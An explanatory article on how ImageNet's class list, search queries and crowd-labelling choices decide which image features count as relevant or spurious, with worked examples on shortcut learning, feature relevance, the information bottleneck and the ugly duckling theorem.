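# How label sets and task definitions decide which image features count in machine-learning evaluation

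## A photograph, its label and what counts as relevant

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers train programs called classifiers on large numbers of pictures already labeled with a category, and they judge a classifier by how often it returns the recorded label for pictures not used in training. The best-known collection for this purpose is ImageNet, a set of photographs from the web. Its standard version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 categories, or classes, with about 1.28 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation, each with one label. People chose the classes and the labels, and their choices influenced which parts of a picture count as evidence and which count as noise, or even as cheating.

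One of the photographs shows a person posing with a fish they have caught. Its label is "tench", the name of the fish. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that the 1,000 classes include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but neither "angler" nor "person". Because each picture has one label and there is no class for the angler, the label names only the fish. Only the pixels that show the fish therefore count as relevant, and the person holding it is treated as background.

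Bell and Wang suggest that the photographer, or the person in the picture, might instead say that its subject is an angler who is proud of the catch and wanted a record of the moment. On that reading, the face and the pose matter at least as much as the fish, and the species hardly matters. The pixels are the same in both cases. Bell and Wang conclude that treating the fish as the only relevant part reflects the available labels and the narrow aims of image classification, not a quality of the image itself. They acknowledge that they are guessing at the photographer's view, but their argument holds even if the guess is wrong, because it requires only that a sensible person could want something else from the picture. It leaves open what follows once someone has decided to focus on the tench.

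### Training and scoring a classifier

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. A feature is any property that a program can compute from those numbers and use, such as a patch of green, the texture of scales, the outline of a fin or a row of fingers. Developers once wrote the code for such features by hand, so they had to state which properties they thought mattered. As Bell and Wang recount, deep learning replaced that work. A neural network now derives its own features from examples. Much of the developers' judgement about what matters has moved into the choice of examples and labels.

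A classifier's label set is the list of classes from which it must choose. For ImageNet-1k, the network turns the pixel values of each photograph into 1,000 scores, one per class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores are arbitrary at the start of training. An optimisation algorithm then goes through the training photographs many times, comparing the scores for each photograph with its recorded label and slightly adjusting the network's internal parameters so that this label would score higher next time. The procedure does not require the score for "tench" to depend on the fish. If a property of the picture helps to raise that score on photographs labelled "tench", the optimisation can strengthen the network's response to it, whether the property lies in the fish or in the hands around it.

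A network with enough parameters could do well on its training photographs by memorising them, so researchers score it on images held out from training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split of the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) identifies it as one of four parts of every benchmark of this kind, along with a learning problem that specifies what to predict, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models.

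Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first answer equals the single recorded label. On the angler's photograph, "tench" scores a point. "Sturgeon" and "scuba diver" both score zero, although "sturgeon" is closer to the right answer. The classifier cannot answer "person". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, report that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most common metric in visual recognition. The best of the ten models they tested, EVA-02, matched the original label on 91.3 percent of the validation images that show at least one ImageNet class.

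Freiesleben and Zezulka set three conditions for interpreting such a score: the held-out images must be independent of the models, they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. If these conditions hold, the score is a sound estimate of how the model would do on further images of the same kind with labels of the same kind. A claim about image classification in general needs more argument because it raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support a ranking of models but not conclusions about their error rates on image classification in general.

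The training and held-out photographs must come from the same distribution, so if the training photographs of tench tend to show hands, the held-out ones tend to show them too. A network that relies on hands to identify tench will then score well on both sets, and its reliance on hands can't be detected from the score alone.

Scores like these help people decide which models to trust and use, including on other people, as in medicine. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that MIT researchers found that the model with the best average score can be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting.

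### Core and spurious features

Researchers call features like the fish "core" if they judge that the features belong to the labelled object or to the intended task. They call features like the hands "spurious" if the features predict the label in the data but they judge that a model should not use them.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, distinguish core features, which are always part of the object's definition, from spurious ones, which tend to occur alongside the object. Their example of a spurious feature is fingers for the class "band aid". Fingers are also a spurious feature for the class "tench", because anglers like to be photographed holding the fish. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found a network that often recognised tench by the fingers.

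In statistics the word "spurious" has a narrower meaning. A correlation between two quantities is spurious if neither causes the other, for instance because a third quantity drives both or because the correlation arose by chance in the sample. Such a correlation can still be reliable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but a forecaster could predict either fairly well from the other. So a lack of causation does not by itself explain why a model should ignore a feature. Some further reason is needed, and the dispute is about where that reason comes from.

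### Two claims and a rival view

One claim is that the label set determines which features are rewarded in training and scoring. Suppose someone kept every ImageNet photograph but replaced the 1,000 classes with two, "person" and "no person". The picture of a person with a tench would then have the same label as the pictures of bridegrooms. The fish would be irrelevant to the label, and a network that responded to hands and faces would do well.

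Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) note in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* that the actual list has only three classes of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Yet they found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 photographs, or 17 percent. For most classes, a face can help a model choose the right label only indirectly, through its association with something else. For example, 59 percent of the photographs in the clothing classes show a face, compared with fewer than 2 percent in the bird classes. To test how much models depended on faces, Yang and colleagues blurred them in both the training and the evaluation images. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the recorded label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average. This small drop fits the claim that faces mostly help indirectly, but it is weak support,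 because a figure with a blurred head is still recognisable as a person.

The label set also limits what researchers notice when they check the labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that more than a fifth of the images they examined contain objects from several classes. Volkov and colleagues went through the whole validation set and put the share at a third. Both figures cover only objects that have a class in the label set, so a T-shirt in the angler's picture would be counted but the angler would not.

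The claim about reward is a little too strong, because the label list determines the right answer but the photographs determine which features lead to it. If most photographers had taken their tench pictures under water, weeds and murky water, rather than fingers, would help a model predict the same label. Any test of the claim therefore has to separate the effect of the label set from the effect of the photographs.

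The other claim is that researchers' reading of the task, and not the data alone, settles which features a model ought to use. Reward cannot settle this, since a model can earn it by using either the fish or the fingers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly: one by shape, one by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one by position. A small network learned the position rule. It did well on held-out images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

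Most people would have sorted by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues accept that the network could not have inferred this preference from its training images, and they describe the intended solution as "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang generalise the point to any fixed training set, since infinitely many functions fit it perfectly. Developers want the model to learn a particular "true function", but they can rarely write it down, and when the model learns a different one, they judge the result a failure because it doesn't match their expectations. On this account, which features are relevant depends on how researchers interpret the task and its application.

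On the main rival view, somebody has to set the task, but some features are then objectively better guides than others, and data can show which. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue for this view in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment about cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can succeed by classifying them by landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80 percent of the cows stand on pasture in one and 90 percent in the other. The link between cows and grass then differs between the countries. Arjovsky and colleagues believe that all cows also have features that make them recognisable anywhere, and that a learning method should look for links that stay the same from place to place.

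They support this with a small calculation. Let a quantity Y equal an input X₁ plus random noise, where X₁ and the noise each have variance σ², and let a second input X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1, whatever σ² is. The best prediction from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is about 0.952 when σ² is 10 and about 0.976 when σ² is 20. This shift in the second coefficient can be measured from the data. But a method that uses both inputs and only minimises error will still put most of its weight on X₂ (about 0.91 when σ² is 10), because X₂ predicts Y better under the current conditions. If a later condition fixes X₂ at a million regardless of Y, that method's predictions become useless, while the rule based on X₁ still works.

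*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about software that chooses algorithms, gives a more recent definition that explicitly compares the training data with the deployment data. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in deployment. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the statistics of the two distributions, not on anyone's opinion of the feature.

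Geirhos and colleagues also lend support to this side. Whether or not relevance is in the eye of the beholder, the rule based on position failed when the stars moved, and a rule based on shape would have kept working. On the rival view, one could test the tench features by collecting pictures from underwater cameras as well as from anglers and checking which features still predict the species. Fingers would fail this test because the underwater pictures would rarely show them.

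The two sides are closer than they first appear, because the test depends on which conditions someone chooses to examine. A fishery that counts tench with underwater cameras has good reason to call fingers spurious. Someone searching an archive for trophy photographs would find the fingers and the pose more useful than any feature peculiar to a tench, and would get the same result from the same statistics. Bell and Wang differ from Arjovsky and colleagues on how much of the judgement is already complete once someone has named the task and the conditions.

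## How ImageNet's classes were chosen and each photograph got one label

ImageNet began with a list of words, whereas a fishery or a picture archive begins with a use for its photographs. A Princeton group that included Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets, briefly defines each set, and links the sets by relations such as "is a". For example, a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and the chain continues through canine and carnivore up to mammal.

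Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, counted about 80,000 noun synsets in WordNet and planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 clean photographs each. WordNet appealed to them because it separates the senses of a word, so that a river bank and a savings bank are different entries, and because it has far more specific categories than people use unprompted. They compared ImageNet with labels from an online game in which two players independently type words for the same picture and try to match. The players mostly typed words at the level of "bird", and much less often words like "sparrow" or "vertebrate", whereas ImageNet already had 147 categories of dog.

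### The search query as the source of the label

For each synset, the team typed its synonyms into several image search engines. An engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they added variants. Because WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian too. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset.

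Tsipras and colleagues point out that this step already determined the label. A picture returned by a search for "whippet" could enter the collection only as a whippet, and nobody had yet looked at it to see what it showed. The angler's photograph is labeled "tench" because someone searched for tench. If a search for fishing reels had returned the same file, it would have been a candidate for "reel", and the fish would have been part of the background.

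The search query also determined which photographs were collected, and so which regularities a network could learn. A search engine finds pictures that people chose to take, put online and describe with a particular word. The query for "tench" therefore supplied both the label and the photographs in which fingers hold the fish. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, observe that ImageNet associates "trout" with fishing trophies and "lobsters" with dinner. Smits and Wevers (2021) add that reliance on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, introduces a temporal bias into such datasets.

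### The question put to crowd workers

Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of image search results are accurate, so they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter the results. Each worker saw the definition of one synset, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and selected the pictures that contained an object of that kind. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture regardless of clutter, the number of objects, or whether something partly hid the object.

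Deng and colleagues said the instruction was intended to capture objects in many positions and surroundings, which is sensible for a collection meant to help computers recognise things outside a studio. But under that instruction, a "yes" means only that the object is somewhere in the picture, not that it is the main subject or that a person asked to describe the picture would mention it. The angler's photograph gets a "yes" as long as the fish is a tench.

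Workers disagreed, especially about fine categories, so the team varied the number of votes by category. For each synset, at least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample. The team used those votes to estimate how likely a picture was to be good given any pattern of answers, then collected votes on the remaining pictures until the estimate passed a threshold. For "cat", two yes votes and no dissent gave a probability of 0.97. For "Burmese cat", the same two votes gave 0.83, and a third yes raised it only to 0.90. Extra votes correct carelessness well but are less effective against ignorance that most of the workers share.

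The workers also did not know what the other classes were. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) includes a picture of a feather boa labeled "quill" and one of a school bus labeled "passenger car." Each label looks plausible to someone who does not know that a better one was available.

To test how much this matters, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and gathered possible labels for each from the top guesses of ten models plus the recorded label. They then asked new workers the original question about each label separately. For nearly 40 percent of the images, the workers selected some other label at least as often as the recorded one. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted as many as ten labels. Other workers, who saw the leading candidates side by side and had to pick one per object, chose substantially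 fewer labels. The 40 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for wrong labels in general, because the models supplied the most plausible alternatives and some of those were correct for a second object. The drop in the number of labels when workers had to choose among them is better evidence that the original question caused part of the confusion.

All of this is consistent with the accuracy that ImageNet's makers reported. Deng and colleagues had an independent group check 80 synsets at each depth of the mammal and vehicle branches, and found that 99.7 percent of the labels were right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers of the competition built on ImageNet checked 1,500 of its test images and found five errors, again about 99.7 percent correct. These checks measure whether a label is true of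 something in the picture, so a label can pass even when another is equally true or describes the picture better.

### Choosing 1,000 classes and 120 breeds of dog

By August 2014 ImageNet had 21,841 synsets and about 14 million images. The competition, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of the synsets, and the 2012 version is called ImageNet-1k. Russakovsky and colleagues write that for the first year the organisers drew synsets at random from those then available and removed by hand the ones that seemed too obscure.

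They also required that no class be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so if "whippet" is a class, "dog" cannot be one. This was meant to prevent overlap, since otherwise every whippet would have two right answers. As a result, a general word is excluded whenever one of its specific kinds is on the list. "Person" is missing because the list includes a bridegroom, a scuba diver and a baseball player, so its absence need not reflect any view that people are unimportant in photographs. The full collection had many more categories for people, which *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) notes that earlier critics found highly problematic. The rule would have permitted "angler", but that class is not on the list.

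In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object it named. They wanted to test whether programs learned "the appearance of the target object itself rather than its image context". To suit this task, they replaced 321 classes that year, removing ones such as "New Zealand beach" that were inherently hard to put a box around. They used the revised list for plain classification too.

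The results of the two tasks suggest why the organisers were concerned about context. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved on each class, and compared classes whose objects take up similar shares of the picture. For large things, such as lions and schooners, classification accuracy was 97.0 percent and accuracy with the box was 82.4 percent. For very large things, such as mosques and toyshops, the figures were 96.4 and 73.4 percent. They conclude that very large things tend to have distinctive backgrounds, which help a program name them but not locate them. That may be right, but the edges of a toyshop are also hard to define, which could lower accuracy with the box.

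In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which brought the number of breeds to 120, or 12 percent of the list. They said this was "to allow for evaluation of more fine-grained object classification". In the same year they ran a trial competition solely on telling the 120 breeds apart. They have kept the same classes since, so the decision still affects every ImageNet-1k score.

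The choice of classes also affects which features are worth learning. Tsipras and colleagues count 24 terrier breeds among ImageNet's classes. Two of them, the Norfolk and the Norwich, look very much alike, but a Norwich terrier's ears stand up and a Norfolk terrier's fold over. A network that didn't use ear shape would have little information for telling them apart, so training on these labels rewards using it. If the list had a single "dog" class instead of separate breeds, ear shape would vary within that class, and the network would do better to give both dogs the same label.

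Coat colour is less straightforward because it separates some breeds and varies within others. Russakovsky and colleagues found this when they had people take the test with 13 example photographs next to each class name. If all the examples of a Kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, had black coats, a person could wrongly rule out a brown one. The name "Kelpie" doesn't indicate whether colour counts, so the person has to infer it from the examples, as a network does.

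Scoring well on the breeds also requires distinctions that most people do not make. One person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with five guesses for each. This person's error rate was 5.1 percent, lower than the 6.8 percent of GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014. But confusions between similar kinds of dog, monkey, snake or bird made up 37 percent of the person's errors and 7 percent of the network's. The person spent several minutes on some pictures of these animals.

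A competition that the organisers started in 2013 comes close to the comparison between "dog" and the breeds. The task was to find every object in a picture, using 200 classes. The organisers wanted categories that people could easily identify, so they merged the bird species into "bird" and used "dog" for all dogs. They took 77 percent of the validation and test pictures from the held-out photographs of the 1,000-class competition. The same photograph of a terrier can therefore have a breed as its correct answer in the 1,000-class competition and "dog" in the 200-class one. The shape of the ears separates right from wrong answers only when the classes are breeds. Because the photographs are the same, this difference comes from the label set alone. But the two competitions also differ in other ways, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of the labels.

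### Overlaps, duplicates, parts and gaps

The rule about ancestors removes only overlap that appears in WordNet's hierarchy. Two classes can be separate in WordNet but hard or impossible to tell apart in a photograph.

Some pairs of classes are near-synonyms. Beyer and colleagues list "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". Tsipras and colleagues found that the labeling task made some pairs harder to tell apart, because the Wikipedia links for laptop and notebook computers overlapped and two swimsuit classes were named "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". "Rifle" and "assault rifle" are also separate classes, although an assault rifle is ordinarily considered a kind of rifle. On the worst pairs, none of the models that Tsipras and colleagues examined did much better than chance at choosing between the two labels. The researchers ask whether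 a model could improve on such pairs without overfitting to the ImageNet test set. If the objects look the same, the test can reward only incidental features that result from how the pictures were found.

The rule allows both "car wheel" and "convertible" as classes because a wheel is not a kind of car, but one photograph can show both. Beyer and colleagues found a car wheel in 40 percent of the photographs labelled "convertible" and a radiator grille, which is also a class, in 17 percent. The wheel in such a photograph is evidence for the label "convertible", but a model that answered "car wheel" would score zero under top-1 accuracy, even though that label is also correct. If the same picture had come from a search for "car wheel", the wheel would be the object and the rest of the car its surroundings.

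Some common things have no class. "Person", "bird" and "dog" are all in the list of 200, but the rule keeps them out of the list of 1,000. A photograph of a mongrel has no correct label among the 120 breeds, though the dog has features of several. Workers could not report such gaps because they were asked only whether a picture contained one given class.

Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, attribute these faults to ImageNet's hierarchy rather than to carelessness. They argue that the hierarchy is based on what words mean rather than how things look. Its class "dulcimer", for example, includes two different kinds of instrument. They propose building the hierarchy from visible properties. Taut strings would define the group of stringed instruments, which could then be divided by the number of strings, such as six or thirteen.

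This would make the classes easier to apply and show readers which features the designers meant to count. But someone would still have to choose the number of strings over, for instance, the shape of the body. Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that people can divide the same group by different properties, and they attribute the variety of possible labels to that choice. Their method records which properties were judged relevant, whereas in ImageNet readers have to infer this from the list of classes.

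### The assumptions behind the collection

Denton and colleagues studied the papers and talks of ImageNet's creators to find the ideas behind these decisions. By their account, the project began when Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, told Li about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in the database. Li proposed a more ambitious version that would, in her words, "map out the entire world of objects".

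Denton and colleagues argue that ImageNet's creators assumed a self-evident connection between nouns and images. They point to the 2009 paper's use of "accuracy" for search results and "verify" for the workers' task, as though each picture had one underlying truth. They also argue that the creators assumed all viewers see alike and are therefore interchangeable. Li's group first tried using undergraduates, but calculated that the labelling would take them 19 years. The group then used about 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers from 167 countries and settled their disagreements by majority vote. The creators did not report the workers' pay or demographics.

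This history relies on what the creators said and what they left out, and it includes nothing written by the workers because almost no such texts exist. The 2009 paper also does not fully fit this history, since Deng and colleagues acknowledged that some synsets, such as "two-year-old horse", are hard to illustrate by definition, and that for others the workers could not reach a majority on any picture. They knew that the connection between word and image was sometimes weak, but they treated this as a measurement problem, to be handled by collecting more votes or leaving the synset nearly empty.

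For many classes that treatment is reasonable. A fish biologist could tell whether a photograph contains a tench, and the answer wouldn't depend on the biologist's background. The criticism has more force against the earlier choice of what to ask, because no number of votes on "does this contain a tench?" can show that the tench was the right thing to ask about.

### Cost, scale and five guesses

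The organisers defend giving each photograph one label by saying they could not have built a collection of this size in any other way. Russakovsky and colleagues calculate that checking 60,000 images for every class in the 200-class competition takes 12 million questions, 80 times the effort of labelling 150,000 images with one object each. By the same calculation, checking ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training images for all 1,000 classes would take about 1.28 billion questions, even if only one person answered each.

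For the 200 classes, the organisers used a cheaper method. They first asked whether a picture contained an animal, and a "no" ruled out every kind of animal at once. But they had to write the hierarchy of questions by hand, which they found surprisingly slow, and they used it on a much smaller collection. They describe using non-expert workers, who made errors on fine categories, as "a tradeoff that had to be made" to label so many images on a reasonable budget.

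The network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge and began the rise of deep learning had 60 million parameters. Denton and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of ImageNet, consider it inconceivable that anyone could have trained the network on the smaller image collections of the time. This need for scale justifies giving each training photograph one label, but it is a weaker reason to treat that label as the only right answer in a test, since the validation set has just 50,000 images.

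Each ImageNet photograph got one label, even if it showed several objects. The organisers give the example of a picture of a strawberry and an apple with the label "strawberry". A program cannot know which fruit to name, so they allowed it five answers, and this became top-5 accuracy. Early on, they also computed the top-1 error and a hierarchical error, which penalised a wrong answer more the further up WordNet one had to go to find a category covering both the predicted and the correct class. Mistaking one breed of dog for another therefore counted as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5, the simplest.

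The measures ranked the programs identically, so it was reasonable to choose a winner with just one, but they give credit for different answers. With five guesses, a program can name both fruits in the picture, but it can also make four wrong guesses about a picture of a single object. Tsipras and colleagues note that this inflates accuracy on such pictures. The shape of a terrier's ears also matters less, because a program that cannot tell a Norfolk from a Norwich terrier can name both. Top-1 accuracy counts only one guess, so a program that answers "apple" for the picture of the two fruits gets no credit.

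## Why relevance can only be defined against a target

In the picture of a strawberry and an apple, the apple's stalk is evidence for the answer "apple" but irrelevant to the answer "strawberry". Computer scientists have written several exact definitions of relevance, and the best-known ones all contain a symbol, usually Y, for the answer that a model should predict. Someone has to decide what Y stands for before anyone can calculate whether a feature is relevant.

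### Strong and weak relevance

Unnecessary columns of data made many learning programs of the 1990s less accurate, so researchers looked for ways to discard such columns. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) showed that the existing definitions of relevance gave odd results on a simple example, and proposed two degrees of relevance instead. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) kept both degrees.

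Suppose each example has features X₁, X₂ and so on, and a label Y. Let Sᵢ be all the features except Xᵢ. Then Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for at least one combination of values that can occur,

p(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ p(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

A feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if someone who already knew every other feature would still sometimes change their estimate of the label on learning Xᵢ. It is weakly relevant if it fails this test but passes when the person knows only some of the other features, or none of them. A feature that never passes is irrelevant.

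Y appears on both sides of the inequality, and the definition does not restrict what Y records. In Kohavi and John's medical example, the features include age, weight and blood pressure, and the label indicates whether a physician determined that the patient had heart disease. Relevance here means relevance to the physician's determination. If physicians tended to overlook the disease in young patients, that would be another reason for age to be relevant to the label.

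Using a relevant feature can make a model less accurate. John and colleagues built a dataset in which four features determine the label exactly and another matches it 75 percent of the time. That feature is weakly relevant because it helps predict the label only when the other four are unknown. A program that learns decision trees put it at the top of its tree and had an error rate of 18.8 percent. When the researchers used a search procedure to drop features that hurt accuracy, the error fell to zero.

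Kohavi and John also describe an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine the label. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it would select only that number, because each patient has a different one. The resulting rule would be useless for new patients.

### Hands and fish in 100 photographs

In a hypothetical collection of 100 fish photographs, 50 show tench and 50 show another fish. Hands are visible in 45 of the tench photographs and 5 of the others.

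| | Hands visible | No hands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Another fish | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of values. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Before anyone looks at a photograph, the species is a fifty-fifty guess, so there is one bit of uncertainty. If hands are visible, the chance of a tench is 90 percent, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits. If no hands are visible, the chance of the other fish is 90 percent, and the remaining uncertainty is again 0.469 bits. Hands therefore carry 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about species.

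Swapping X and Y leaves the formula unchanged, so species also carries 0.531 bits of information about hands. We cannot tell from this number alone which of the two is the signal and which is a proxy, a stand-in that happens to accompany the signal.

If the label is "which fish", designers will regard the fish's body as the signal and the hands as a proxy. A classifier that uses only the hands gets 90 of the 100 photographs right. If the label for the same photographs is instead "is someone holding it", and a fish counts as held whenever hands are visible, the hands become the signal and the species becomes a proxy. A classifier that identifies tench and labels each one "held" also gets 90 right.

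Changing the label also swaps which feature is strongly relevant and which is weakly relevant, provided that every photograph shows the fish clearly enough to identify it. If the label is the species, the fish's body is strongly relevant and the hands are only weakly relevant, because they add nothing once the species is known from the body. If the label is whether someone is holding the fish, the reverse is true. But if some of the fish were too blurred to identify, the hands would become strongly relevant to the species label too.

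Suppose a third label records whether a photograph fits the usual pattern, with "yes" for tench that someone is holding and for other fish that nobody is holding. The answer is "yes" for 90 photographs. These include 90 percent of the tench and 90 percent of the other fish, so knowing the species alone gives no information about the answer. Knowing only whether hands are visible gives none either, but knowing both determines the answer. Someone testing whether a classifier relied on hands would need the ten photographs labeled "no".

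### The information bottleneck

A real photograph contains far more than two facts, so a model has to discard most of it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the choice of what to keep into a calculation. Let X be the original signal and T a compressed version of it. The method looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term measures how many bits T retains about the signal, and the second rewards the bits T carries about Y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best T retains nothing, and as β grows the best T keeps finer detail.

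In the fish example, X consists of the two facts in the table, species and hands. The table below gives the formula's value for four possible versions of T when β is 2. Lower values are better.

| What T keeps | Bits retained about X | Value if Y is species | Value if Y is holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Species | 1 | −1 | −0.062 |
| Hands | 1 | −0.062 | −1 |
| Both | 1.469 | −0.531 | −0.531 |

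The best T keeps the species and discards the hands when Y is the species label, and does the opposite when Y is the holding label. No other T could do better than −1 in either case, because T can carry at most one bit about Y and must carry at least one bit about X for every bit about Y.

The existing theory of compression required engineers to specify in advance how bad each kind of distortion was. Tishby and colleagues objected that choosing this penalty arbitrarily amounts to "an arbitrary feature selection". Their method derives the penalty from the joint statistics of the input X and the target Y. Two inputs can share a code with little penalty if they lead to similar predictions about Y. For example, when Y is species, an image of a tench being held can share a code with an image of a tench that isn't being held.

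But relevance then depends on the choice of Y. Tishby and colleagues point out that a speech recording has different relevant features when Y is a transcript than when Y is the speaker's identity. They call Y the "relevance variable", a name that *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) still uses. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of methods that learn without labels, describes the goal as extracting "only the relevant information that X contains about Y".

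### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in the 1960s implies that, if every possible property counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two. An ugly duckling is then as much like a swan as one swan is like another. This makes it hard to define relevance without Y by grouping photographs by overall similarity and treating whatever the members of a group share as relevant.

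An example with four photographs shows why relevance can only be defined against a target. Suppose A shows a held tench, B a loose tench, C a held sturgeon and D a loose sturgeon. If we treat every set of photographs as a property that its members share, {A, B} is "shows a tench" and {A, C} is "shows a held fish". There are 2⁴ = 16 sets, including the empty one. The sets that contain both A and B are {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. There are 2^(4−2) = 4 of them because C and D can each be in or out. The same is true for any other pair, so any two photographs share exactly four properties.

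This applies even to A and D, which differ in both species and whether the fish is held. They share the property {A, D}, which is "shows a held tench or a loose sturgeon". Most people would not think to count it, but if it counts as much as "shows a tench", it makes up for the missing resemblance.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and has been examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The emeralds already examined cannot show which word to use, just as a training set in which every tench is in someone's hands cannot show whether "tench" refers to the fish or to the grip.

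The theorem shows only that similarity needs some weighting or selection of properties. It does not show that every weighting is equally good, or that the weights have to come from human interests. Nor does it show that all things really are equally similar. The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls that conclusion absurd and asks which assumption to give up. The theorem also does not apply to prediction once someone has chosen a label, because features can then differ in how much they reveal about that label, as they do in the fish example.

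### Natural kinds and simple properties

One could object that "tench" is a better category than "held tench or loose sturgeon", and that this is a fact about the world. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects the structure of nature and not only the interests of the people using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the chemical elements as the standard example. A chlorine nucleus has 17 protons and an argon nucleus has 18, with no atom in between. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts such categories with "footwear under $100", which reflects a shopper's budget.

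Natural kinds are useful because they support further inferences. Someone who knows that a fish is a tench can infer a good deal about its anatomy and diet, but knowing that somebody is holding it reveals little about the fish. This is a good reason to give more weight to species than to whether the fish is being held when the subject is fish. The argument would gain some support if models trained without labels also grouped photographs by species.

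This idea is hard to turn into a rule about which properties count. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but not ones formed with "or" or "not", which would rule out "held tench or loose sturgeon". Blumson argues that Armstrong's rule excludes far too much. If "tench" and "held" are both real properties of one fish, then "held tench" is too. But "tench" is equivalent to "tench or held tench", which the rule forbids unless "tench" and "held tench" are the same property. The same argument applies to "held", so the fish has only one property, and any two different fish have nothing in common.

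Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them, so that joining two properties with "or" never produces one with more weight than either part. This rule does not favour "tench" over the odd property in the four photographs, because "tench" is equivalent to "held tench or loose tench", so the extra weight has to come from somewhere else. David Lewis thought it came from nature, and Goodman thought it came from what people consider important, but Blumson leaves the question open.

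The weights might instead come from simplicity. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, treats each property as a computer program that picks out the things that have it, and gives shorter programs more weight. At one setting, each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. If all programs get equal weight, the ugly duckling theorem applies again.

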